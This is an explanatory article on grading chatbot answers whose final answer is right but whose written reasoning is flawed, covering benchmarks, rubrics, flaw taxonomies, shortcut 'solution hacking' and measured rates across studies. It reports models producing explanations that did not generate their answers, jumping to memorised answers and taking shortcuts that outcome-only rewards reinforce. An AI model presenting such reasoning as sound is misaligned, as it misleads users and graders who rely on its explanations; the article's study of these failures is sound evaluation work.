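# Scoring chatbot answers when the final choice is right but the written reasoning is flawed or inconsistent

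## The final answer and the written reasoning as two things to score

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually reply to an exam question with a final answer and some text that leads up to it or explains it. Anyone who tests these models has to decide which of the two to score. The choice greatly affects the result when the final answer is right but the reasoning is faulty, and matters little when both are good or both are bad.

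Suppose two pupils have to simplify 16/64. One divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. The other strikes out the 6 in each number and also gets 1/4. Striking out digits has no basis in arithmetic, since the 6 in 16 stands for six and the 6 in 64 stands for sixty, but the mistake is easy to miss when the result is correct. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), retells a story from the lecturer Haim Shapira, who cancelled the sixes in front of a class of engineering students and heard no objection for more than a minute. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same fraction in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six kinds of unsound solution they found in a language model's mathematics.

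### Benchmarks, keys, graders and rubrics

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to different models to compare them. Most benchmarks come with an answer key of reference answers. The written reasoning, or rationale, is whatever steps or explanation the model writes for its final answer, whether or not those steps caused the answer. A grader judges the output, and can be a person or an automated grader, meaning a language model or a trained scoring model that judges another model's reasoning.

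A grader of reasoning needs a rubric, meaning written instructions that define what counts as a flaw and how much credit to give. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, a 2026 paper on language models as judges, uses two rubrics for the same output. Under the first, the grader gives 1 or 0 based only on the option the model selected. Under the second, the grader gives 0 to 5 for the validity, coherence, relevance and completeness of the explanation. The pupil who cancelled the sixes would get full marks for correctness and very few for reasoning. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), a test of reasoning about images that contain text, also scores the two separately, with fixed rules for the answers and a language model that judges only the visible reasoning.

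The word "visible" matters because current models often write at length before they reply, and developers may not see all of that text. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Reasoning models*, this working text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). OpenAI does not release it, but developers can request a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a separate model writes the summary. Anthropic's recent models return no working text unless the developer requests the summary.

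An outside grader may therefore see only the explanation in the reply. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had this problem when they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to forecast rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Depending on the prompt, the model used an average of about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden working per case, and the summary of that working was empty in 7% to 50% of cases. They graded only the legal assessment in the reply and treated the rest like a student's scratch notes.

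A grader who reads the full working is still judging text, which may be a poor record of the computation that produced the answer. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about step-by-step text in general. In the fraction example, a model could retrieve "1/4" from its training data and then write out the division by 16, or it could write something clumsy after a computation that works well on other fractions.

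### The four combinations

A final answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning for it sound or flawed. All four combinations can occur with 16/64:

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Divides both numbers by 16 and answers 1/4 | Strikes out the sixes and answers 1/4 |
| **Wrong answer** | Divides both numbers by 16, gets 1/4, then enters 1/5 by a slip | Subtracts 10 from both numbers, gets 6/54 and answers 1/9 |

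Answer-only scoring gives full credit whenever the final answer matches the key, without checking the reasoning. It therefore merges the two combinations in the top row, so division and digit-cancelling earn the same mark. Many researchers, including Mang and colleagues, call a correct answer with flawed reasoning a "false positive", because the answer check comes out positive for a solution that does not deserve it. Answer-only scoring can hide many of these. On 146 olympiad-style problems in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models gave the right answer 80.1% of the time but sound reasoning 39.7% of the time.

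Answer-only scoring also merges the two cases in the bottom row, giving a wrong answer zero whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. This matters little in mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the earliest faulty step in thousands of model-written solutions. Fewer than 1% had a wrong final answer but no fault that the experts could find, and the researchers discarded them. Under some definitions this combination cannot occur, because the line that states the final answer counts as a step, so entering 1/5 after a correct division is itself a flaw in the reasoning. The distinction matters more in law, where, as Raina and colleagues point out, a forecast can differ from the court's ruling because the case is ambiguous or the model lacked context. They put the quality of the legal reasoning ahead of the accuracy of the forecast.

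What counts as flawed reasoning depends on the rubric. The experts in *ProcessBench* counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing justifications that affect the solution's validity as errors. Under a rubric that penalizes missing justifications, a solution can fail even if every statement in it is true.

### Why answer-only scoring became standard

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), for example, introduced a benchmark of competition problems in which every final answer sits inside a typesetting command that draws a box. A program extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the key, allowing for different ways of writing the same answer. The program ignores any steps the model writes above the box. The main measure is accuracy, the share of questions with a matching answer.

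The scoring program in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) uses much the same procedure. It takes the last boxed answer in each reply. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, it compares a letter from A to D with the answer key. If the program cannot extract an answer, it marks the reply wrong.

Scoring only the final answer is cheap because nobody has to read the reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, could mark the answers to MATH problems automatically but saw no simple way to automate the marking of steps, so they paid people to label them and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Harder problems need annotators with rarer expertise, and Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics and assigned three to five of them to each solution.

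Answer-only scores are also hard to dispute, because an answer either matches the key or doesn't, and anyone with the outputs can repeat the comparison. The matching method does leave some room for argument. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that different programs for extracting answers can shift a model's accuracy on MATH by up to 5%, because answers there may be complicated formulas. Better matching software can narrow that gap, but it can't resolve a disagreement about whether an argument holds.

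Cost does not explain every decision to score only the final answer. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, from November 2026, describes a language model that reads contest solutions in full and grades them. The grading prompt allows the model to use the reasoning only as a clue to whether the final answer is trustworthy, and forbids credit for method or rigour.

### The first comparisons of outcome and step feedback

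Researchers began to distinguish a language model's answer from its reasoning largely when studying how to train models. A model can be trained with outcome feedback, which is based on whether the final answer is right, or with step feedback, which most papers call process feedback and which covers each step of the solution.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. One version of the model trained on its own solutions, filtered by final answer, and another trained on solutions written by people. With a majority vote over 96 attempts per problem, the two versions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. Human annotators then read solutions with correct final answers, 200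 problems for each model, and found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of them for the outcome-trained version and 11.4% for the version that imitated people. These rates are rough. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both annotators must agree on an error, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one is enough.

One of their examples is similar to the cancelled sixes. The problem is to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

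Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder MATH problems. They trained two reward models to score solutions, one on final answers and the other on human labels for individual steps. Each model then picked the best of many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained model's picks had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, and it beat the outcome-trained model however many solutions there were to choose from. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. The researchers graded the picks by their final answers, so the results show that training on steps helps to find right answers, but they don't directly measure how often the chosen solutions were sound.

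Later work has mostly tried to get the benefit of step feedback without the human labour. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check steps by rewarding it only for a correct verdict on the final outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any trained step grader is opaque and can be gamed, and replaces it with checks a program can run.

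### Three purposes of a score

Whether the cancelled sixes deserve credit depends on what the score is for. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) adopt the measurement theorist Samuel Messick's idea that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A score is evidence only about what the grader checked. In 13 of 25 software tasks they audited, a program could alter data it was supposed to preserve and still pass every test. Passing those tests is fair evidence that the program runs but poor evidence that its output is right.

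One purpose of scoring is to estimate what a model can do on new questions, and digit-cancelling rarely works on other fractions. If the numerator has the digits a and b, and the denominator has the digits b and c, striking out b leaves a/c, which is right only if 9ac + bc = 10ab. Of the 360 fractions smaller than 1 with this layout and no zeros, only four satisfy the equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* gives the same four as the complete list for two-digit numbers. On 13/39, the method gives 1/9, but the correct value is 1/3.

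Both pupils score 100% on a test that contains only 16/64. On a test of all 360 fractions, the pupil who divides still scores 100% but the pupil who cancels scores about 1%, so the test distinguishes them without anyone reading their work. Answer-only scoring can therefore estimate ability well if there are many questions and they are new to the model and hard to guess. Reading the reasoning is more useful when the test is short or the questions are similar, though it can mislead if the written steps are not the ones that produced the answer.

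Another purpose is to decide whether a reader can rely on the explanation, and a long run of correct answers is little help with that. A student who learns to simplify fractions from the cancelled sixes will get nearly every other fraction wrong, however accurate the model is. Uesato and colleagues reported faulty steps separately from wrong answers with education in mind, because a tutoring service can easily filter out wrong answers but has much more difficulty filtering out bad solutions that reach the right answer. In the legal study by Raina and colleagues, the reasoning score rose without an improvement in the forecasts. When the prompt included an expert's description of the proper reasoning, law students rated the model's steps as more comprehensive, at 4.45 out of 5 against 3.95. The forecasts matched the court in 77% of cases instead of 82%, a difference of one case out of 22, and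 always forecasting "violation" would also have scored 77%.

Readers do not reliably spot flawed reasoning themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers judged 57.3% of them correct, while those who also saw an explanation arguing for each answer judged 66.0% correct. Most of the increase came from answers that were right, but participants also accepted slightly more of the wrong ones. Participants who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 57.3%, the same as the answer-only group, but 60.4% of their judgements were accurate, compared with 53.8% in the answer-only group. Each group had 25 people, so none of these differences is precise.

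A score can also be used for training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely in future. If only the final answer is rewarded, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 earns as much as dividing the top and bottom by 16. Mang and colleagues partly blame such rewards for the unsound solutions they collected. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and step feedback elsewhere. For simplifying fractions, the final answer is a reliable measure over many varied questions, but it is incomplete on 16/64 because both methods give 1/4.

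Cancelling the sixes should lose credit for all three purposes, at least when 16/64 is the only question. With a milder fault, the right score depends on the purpose. Suppose a model writes that 16 is a prime number, that 16 goes into 64 four times, and that 16/64 is therefore 1/4. The false remark about primes is an incidental error because the argument does not use it, whereas cancelling the sixes is a decisive error because the whole argument depends on it. For an estimate of how the model will do on other fractions, full credit seems right, because division by a common factor works on all of them. A teacher would want the remark corrected before any student saw it. A developer who uses the score for training has a harder choice, because full reward also reinforces the false remark, while no reward discourages a valid division.

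## How a right answer comes out of faulty reasoning

Faulty reasoning can reach a right answer in several ways, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Mang and colleagues sorted these ways into six types after studying 680 solutions to 170 competition problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories. Four PhD students then read the solutions, classified the flaws and noted any that did not fit the draft categories.

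| Flaw | Name in the paper | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Neglected Operational Preconditions | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Numerical Coincidence | 22 |
| Pattern generalised from a few cases | Inductive Overgeneralization | 21 |
| Sudden jump to the answer | Miracle Steps | 21 |
| Unproved assumption that happens to hold | Unverified Assumptions | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Outcome Irrelevance | 15 |

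All the solutions came from one small model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that Mang and colleagues had trained by rewarding only right final answers. Larger models make the same kinds of mistakes, as some of the cases below show, but the proportions in the table may not hold for them.

### Errors, gaps and coincidences

Some errors don't affect the final answer. If a question asks for the absolute value of x, a model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 still answers 5. Two errors can also cancel each other out. A model that works out 12 × 15 as 130 + 50 gets both parts wrong, since 12 × 10 is 120 and 12 × 5 is 60, but it still gets the correct total, 180.

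Generalising from a few cases is a different kind of fault, because every calculation may be correct. Suppose a model computes n² + n for n = 1, 2 and 3, gets 2, 6 and 12, and concludes that the result is always even. The conclusion is right, because n² + n equals n(n + 1) and one of two consecutive whole numbers must be even, but the three cases don't prove it. The same method would support the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The result is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it is 41 × 41.

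Stronger models do this too. One competition problem builds a triangle of numbers in which each inner entry is 1 more than the sum of the two above it, and asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet noticed that a function they were tracking had the same value at 21 as at 1, and claimed without proof that it repeats. The last digits of the row sums do repeat every 20 rows, because row n adds up to 2ⁿ − n, but a single match is poor evidence for that. The sums of rows 1 and 7 also end in the same digit, yet the sum of row 2 ends in 2 and the sum of row 8 ends in 8.

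Language models generalize from a few examples so often when solving inequalities that Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built an automated grader just to detect this flaw. Their problems typically concern all positive values of a, b and c, so no finite set of examples can settle them.

Unchecked conditions were the most frequent type in the table. Suppose a model is asked to find the largest x for which x² = 2x. It divides both sides by x and gets x = 2, which is right. But dividing by x is valid only if x is not zero, and zero is also a solution. Missing it doesn't change the answer here because 2 is larger. If the question were how many solutions the equation has, the same division would give one instead of two.

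An unproved assumption can also lead to a right answer. Asked for the largest area of a triangle with perimeter 12, a model may assume that the triangle is equilateral, take the side as 4 and get the right area, 4√3. The largest triangle is indeed equilateral, but proving this is the hard part of the problem, and the model has skipped it. In a harder case, two rectangles ABCD and EFGH have the corners D, E, C and F on one line, and A, D, H and G on one circle. Given the side lengths, the task is to find CE. Mang and colleagues tried four leading models, and all four overlooked that the points on the line could come in different orders. The order in which the problem names them leads to the expected answer, 104, but the same lengths also fit an arrangement in which CE is 294. A lenient reader might say that the wording implies the order, and not count this as a flaw.

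A wrong method can produce the right answer by numerical coincidence. Some competitions accept only whole numbers, so when the solution to a problem is a fraction m/n, contestants submit m + n. One wrong derivation gave a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, but the numerator and denominator add up to 29 in both cases.

Another coincidence is harder to see. A process reflects a point in the horizontal axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the vertical axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Undoing six rounds takes 18 moves, but the model counted each move as a whole round. It made only six moves, which undid two rounds, and stopped at (−7, −1). That is the right answer because one round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y) and a second sends it back, so any even number of rounds leaves the point where it started. With four rounds,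 the same mistake would give (−7, 3), which is wrong.

A differently trained version of the model reached the answer by a valid argument, using the fact that two rounds cancel. It then added an unnecessary check and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Mang and colleagues count both solutions as correct answers with flawed reasoning, even though the error in the second is incidental, unlike the decisive confusion in the first.

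### Sudden jumps and the answer without reasoning

The remaining type, which Mang and colleagues call a "miracle step", is a jump from failed or confused work to a correct result. In one solution, the model set up a wrong equation and solved it to get x = −827. On the next line it gave the correct answer, x = 73, without going back to the equation or explaining the change.

A second example shows that one solution can contain several of the six flaws. The problem was to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation for all positive whole numbers. The model tried two pairs, found that neither worked, and then proposed f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. This is the right pair, but nothing in the solution leads to it. The model checked it only at n = 1 before accepting it for every n, and later made a calculation error that did not affect the answer.

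Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the correct answer without writing any steps. They made it write only a final answer and used beam search, which extends the most probable partial outputs in parallel, to list its top 64 candidates. The correct answer was in the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It appeared for 83% of the problems on which the model had made a sudden jump, compared with 63% of those on which it had reached the right answer through reasoning with other flaws.

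These rates are high for competition mathematics. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the four benchmarks, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model therefore has some way of reaching the answers that does not depend on written reasoning.

The gap between 83% and 63% is less reliable. The annotated sample contained only 21 sudden jumps. If the probe used the problems from that sample, the 83% is based on at most 21 problems, and about four fewer hits would have lowered it to 63%. The test is also lenient, since it counts an answer in 60th place as a hit even though the model would rarely give that answer.

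The test may also be too strict. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after the first 10%. From that point, they let the model continue freely eight times and, separately, added words that forced it to answer at once. For 208 of 500 MATH problems, or 42%, the free continuations reliably reached the right answer but the forced answer was wrong. One problem was to add up 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to −100. All eight free continuations gave the correct total, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Wang and Zhu took only the most probable forced answer, and a list of 64 would have missed fewer right answers. Still, a model may be close to an answer that doesn't appear under such conditions.

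### Memory, guessing or estimation

Mang and colleagues consider four explanations for how the model had access to the answers. They doubt that the problems were easy, because the model succeeded on fewer than 20% of attempts at competition-level sets such as AIME, even when it wrote out its reasoning. They also doubt that the answers were easy to guess. None of the benchmarks offered a short list of options, and OlympiadBench answers include formulas, intervals and sets of numbers as well as integers.

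Deciding between memory and estimation is harder. A model that saw a problem and its answer during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, might recall the answer without being able to derive it. Mang and colleagues consider this a likely contributor.

Independent evidence shows that the model had seen some of the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the first part of benchmark problems and asked them to continue. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that Mang and colleagues started from, reproduced the rest word for word for 21.8% of MATH-500 problems, 33.7% of American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems and 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems. For AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer, the rate was 0%. The model also answered 38.6% of the AMC problems correctly whether it was given the full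 text or only the first 80%.

A model can remember a problem without jumping to its answer. When Wu and colleagues inspected right answers from related Qwen models, they found coherent chains of reasoning and concluded that the training data may have included worked solutions. A model that remembers a full solution can write it out, and a grader will find nothing wrong. A model that remembers the answer but not the working would probably jump suddenly to the answer. Wu and colleagues did not test OlympiadBench, so their evidence covers three of the four benchmarks.

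The main rival explanation is that the model estimates the answer from details of the problem, and the candidate lists give this some support. Mang and colleagues print part of the list for an AIME problem whose answer is 468. Twelve of the thirteen numbers shown, including 156, 208, 312 and 468, are multiples of 13, which is the radius of the circumscribed circle of the triangle in the problem. The model seems to have combined the given numbers in plausible ways, not just retrieved a stored answer. For a problem whose answer is 809, the list includes 807, 808 and 810, which also looks like an estimate with some uncertainty. Mang and colleagues argue that if estimation were the main cause, the model should do much worse on OlympiadBench, where the answers are far more varied. They describe the rates across benchmarks as comparable, but the rates range from 33% to 73%, so that description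 is open to doubt.

Memorisation and estimation both predict that a model will jump to the answer more often when the answer is within its reach, so comparing 83% with 63% can't show which explanation is right. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for memorisation is correlational. Counting sudden jumps on problems published after the model's training would be more informative, since estimation could help there but memory could not. The AIME problems in their study were from 2024, and the model had partly memorised them.

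### Shortcuts in which every step is true

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines "solution hacking" as reaching the right final answer but replacing the required reasoning at an essential step with a shortcut such as searching or guessing. Each line of the solution may be true, even though the model has avoided the work the problem was meant to test. In most of the cases so far, by contrast, a careful reader can point to a line that is false or does not follow.

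In their main example, Ren and colleagues give the model a 32-digit number N, tell it that N is the product of six consecutive primes, and ask it to find them. If the six are close together, each must be near the sixth root of N, which the model calculated as about 200,162.3. It then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 to see which were prime, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave N. The six primes were correct. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model used a local search instead of the number theory they expected.

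One can object that the search proves the answer, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes and any six primes that multiply to N must be it. Whether the method deserves credit depends on what the problem was meant to test, and an exhaustive search is a legitimate method for some problems.

Ren and colleagues distinguish five kinds of shortcut and put the rest in a catch-all category. A panel of language models assigned the labels without seeing the answer key, so the shares below include shortcuts that led to wrong answers as well as right ones.

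| Shortcut | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration of candidates, often incomplete | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Guessing a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Guessing a formula | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
| Guessing an answer and checking that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |
| Flagged solutions | 405 | 139 | 138 |

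Incomplete enumeration often means finding a solution without proving that there are no others. One problem that Mang and colleagues gave to leading models asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude 4 Sonnet found one pair by trial, tried some others without success, and correctly answered that there was only one. A short proof uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is never smaller than 32ab, and that the two sides are equal only when a = 1/2 and b = 1. Without an argument like this, a few failed attempts are very weak evidence about the infinitely many pairs the model did not try.

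Formula guessing was the most common shortcut in mathematics and dominated in physics. In one physics problem, the task is to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, whose unstretched length is zero, from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck on the forces and wrote, "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact". It then stated, correctly, that the curve is a parabola and added a two-line justification. This is close to a sudden jump, except that the model said it was recalling the result.

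A model asserted a formula for the longest closed tour through an even number of equally spaced points on a circle. It checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points and then used it for 1,038, but gave no argument that longer tours were impossible.

Chemistry problems often ask for the identity of a substance, which a model can recall and then compare with the data. In one case the unknown was a thallium salt, and the decisive clue was that the metal made up 81% of its mass. The model started from thallium sulfate, calculated that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. This showed that the sulfate fit the clue, but the model gave no reason to choose it over thallium carbonate or thallium nitrate because it never calculated their figures, which are 87% and 77%.

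Searching, enumeration and pattern guessing together made up 24.7% of the flagged solutions in mathematics but less than 7% in physics and chemistry. Ren and colleagues suggest that these methods need a target that is easy to check, such as an integer, and that physics derivations and chemical identifications rarely have one. The exact shares are uncertain because a human expert and an earlier version of the automated grader assigned the same category to only 47.8% of a sample of 67 solutions that both had flagged.

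### Why checking each step does not catch these

A step checker examines a solution line by line for errors. In the primes example, it would confirm that the sixth root is about 200,162, that the chosen numbers are prime and that their product is N. In the thallium example, it would confirm that the sulfate is 81% thallium. The fault there is that the solution omits the calculations for the other salts, so the checker has no line to mark as wrong.

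A stricter checker could test whether each statement follows from the previous ones, as well as whether it is true. That would catch the claim that only one pair (a, b) works, since the failed attempts do not support it. Sheng and colleagues use a separate grader to find such gaps, including missing transitions and unjustified claims. But a checker of this kind would have no obvious reason to reject the six-primes solution, because the search supports the answer and the complaint is about the choice of method. To object to the method, a grader would need information about which skill the problem was meant to test.

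Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker, modelled on the error-finding task in *ProcessBench*, on 226 solutions with right answers. It flagged 85.3% of the 109 solutions with shortcuts, but it also flagged 53.0% of the 117 without shortcuts, because of small local slips. The checker tested for a different kind of fault, so its flags did little to separate solutions that skipped the central step from those that included it but had a minor mistake elsewhere.

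## How often right answers rest on faulty reasoning

In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues published some of the first counts of correct answers with flawed reasoning on four mathematics benchmarks. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. For each benchmark, the researchers took a fixed number of solutions with correct final answers and counted those in which experts had found a faulty step.

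| Benchmark | Level | Right answers checked | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High-school competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of right answers with faulty reasoning was higher on harder problems for all the models, and no model was much worse than the others. Because missing justifications could count as errors, a model that guessed the answer to an olympiad problem and omitted the proof would fail.

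The true rates may be higher. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed on the first faulty step or agreed that there was none, which led them to discard about 30% of solutions. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the sound solutions that were kept but only 47.8% of the flawed ones, most of which had wrong answers. The discarded solutions were therefore probably flawed more often than the kept ones.

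Reported rates also depend on how a study settles disagreements between annotators. Zheng and colleagues' figure of 3.5% on GSM8K is far below the rates that Uesato and colleagues found on the same benchmark two years earlier. But the earlier rates fell by more than half when both annotators had to agree on an error, and Zheng and colleagues required three people to agree, so better models may explain only a small part of the difference.

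Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, checked solutions from other open models by hand and also found more flawed reasoning on harder benchmarks. Their annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Model size was a poor predictor of flawed reasoning. On AIME problems, flawed reasoning was less common among the right answers of a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters than among those of a general model with 70 billion. The larger model more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

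### Reasoning models on olympiad problems

*Right Is Not Enough* examines DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, more recent models that learned to reason at length through rewards for right final answers. On the 146 olympiad-style problems, 117 answers were right, but 59 of those (50.4%) had flawed reasoning.

| Source of the problems | Right answers | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 24 (46.2%) |
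| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 52 | 22 (42.3%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 13 (100%) |

In the text, the researchers describe 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions as flawed, but in their table 57.7% is the share of right answers in that dataset that have sound reasoning.

Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the solutions in three rounds, with a different person in each round. They passed a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, which is close to the standard for a written proof. This standard helps explain the result for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model can often find the answer to such a problem by trying small cases, but proving that answer is correct is much harder. Still, 13 solutions are too few for a reliable rate.

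Mang and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. They chose problems that a much smaller model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but with flawed reasoning behind every right answer.

| Model | Right answers | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (13.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (29.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42.3%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48.0%) |

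These percentages are probably higher than they would be on ordinary competition problems, because the selection favours problems whose answers are easier to reach than to justify. They still allow a rough comparison of the four models. The difference between GPT-5 and o4-mini is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be.

### Shortcuts at three levels of difficulty

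Ren and colleagues used their panel of automated graders to measure how often models' solutions contained shortcuts, such as guessing a formula that the model was supposed to derive. They tested eleven models, from GPT-4.1 (April 2025) to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The easiest problems came from textbooks and the lower levels of MATH, the next hardest from competitions, and the hardest from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. The table gives the percentage of solutions with a shortcut.

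| Problems | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | All three subjects | All three, strongest model versions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Competition | 38.3 | 15.9 | 32.5 | 28.3 | 16.1 |
| HLE | 41.3 | 26.9 | 39.4 | 37.4 | 26.3 |

The last column is the fairest test of difficulty. Only leading models attempted the textbook problems, while all eleven models attempted the others, so weaker models account for part of the increase from 2.2% to 37.4%. Among the strongest versions from each model family, shortcuts still become about twelve times as common.

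All these percentages include solutions with wrong answers. This makes little difference on the textbook problems, where the models answered 89.1% correctly. Even if every shortcut led to a right answer, only about 2.5% of right answers would involve one. On harder problems, the difference can be large. Claude Opus 4.8 used a shortcut in 38.2% of all its solutions to competition and HLE problems, but in 23.7% of those with right answers.

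Among right answers to these harder problems, the share that contained a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. The 44.1% figure is unrepresentative because GPT-4.1 was the weakest model and answered only 10.1% of the problems correctly. The share was below 24% for nine of the eleven models.

Ren and colleagues regard their rates as minimums because the automated graders missed more shortcuts than they wrongly flagged, compared with experts. They also used expert labels on 300 solutions to correct an earlier grader's figures for three leading models. The correction raised the estimated share of solutions with shortcuts from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, 13% to 22% in physics and 21% to 38% in chemistry. These figures cover wrong answers as well as right ones, so the share among right answers might change by a different amount.

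Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of 289 harder problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Ren and colleagues used one outside grader for each family, so trends within a family are more reliable than comparisons between families.

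### False steps in physics solutions

A solution can avoid shortcuts and still contain false statements. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) checked for false statements in 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) contained an error.

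Their rubric defined an error as a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier steps. A false claim counted even if it was irrelevant or the model later corrected it. Omitted derivations and plausible but unsupported claims did not count. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated and labelled all of them. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without knowing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models. That author's judgement determined the label for 16 of the 24 solutions, so another careful reader might get a somewhat different number.

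Yeadon and colleagues then sorted the 24 errors by their effect on the argument.

| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Corrected later, or part of an exploratory attempt | 8 |
| Side claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
| Numerical or algebraic error that left the answer unchanged | 7 |
| Failure of the argument for the answer | 2 |

Errors in the first three rows are mostly incidental. In a problem on quantum information, a model wrote that a matrix had rank one, but several steps later calculated the correct rank and used that. In another problem, a model had to find the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab of material. The model wrongly assumed that the transmitted wave had a fixed wavelength, when the slab fixes its frequency. The mistake affected the description of the wave's phase but not its amplitude. A third model put the same wrong factor, which could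 only be 1 or −1, into two parts of a calculation. Multiplying the parts squared the factor, so it disappeared from the answer.

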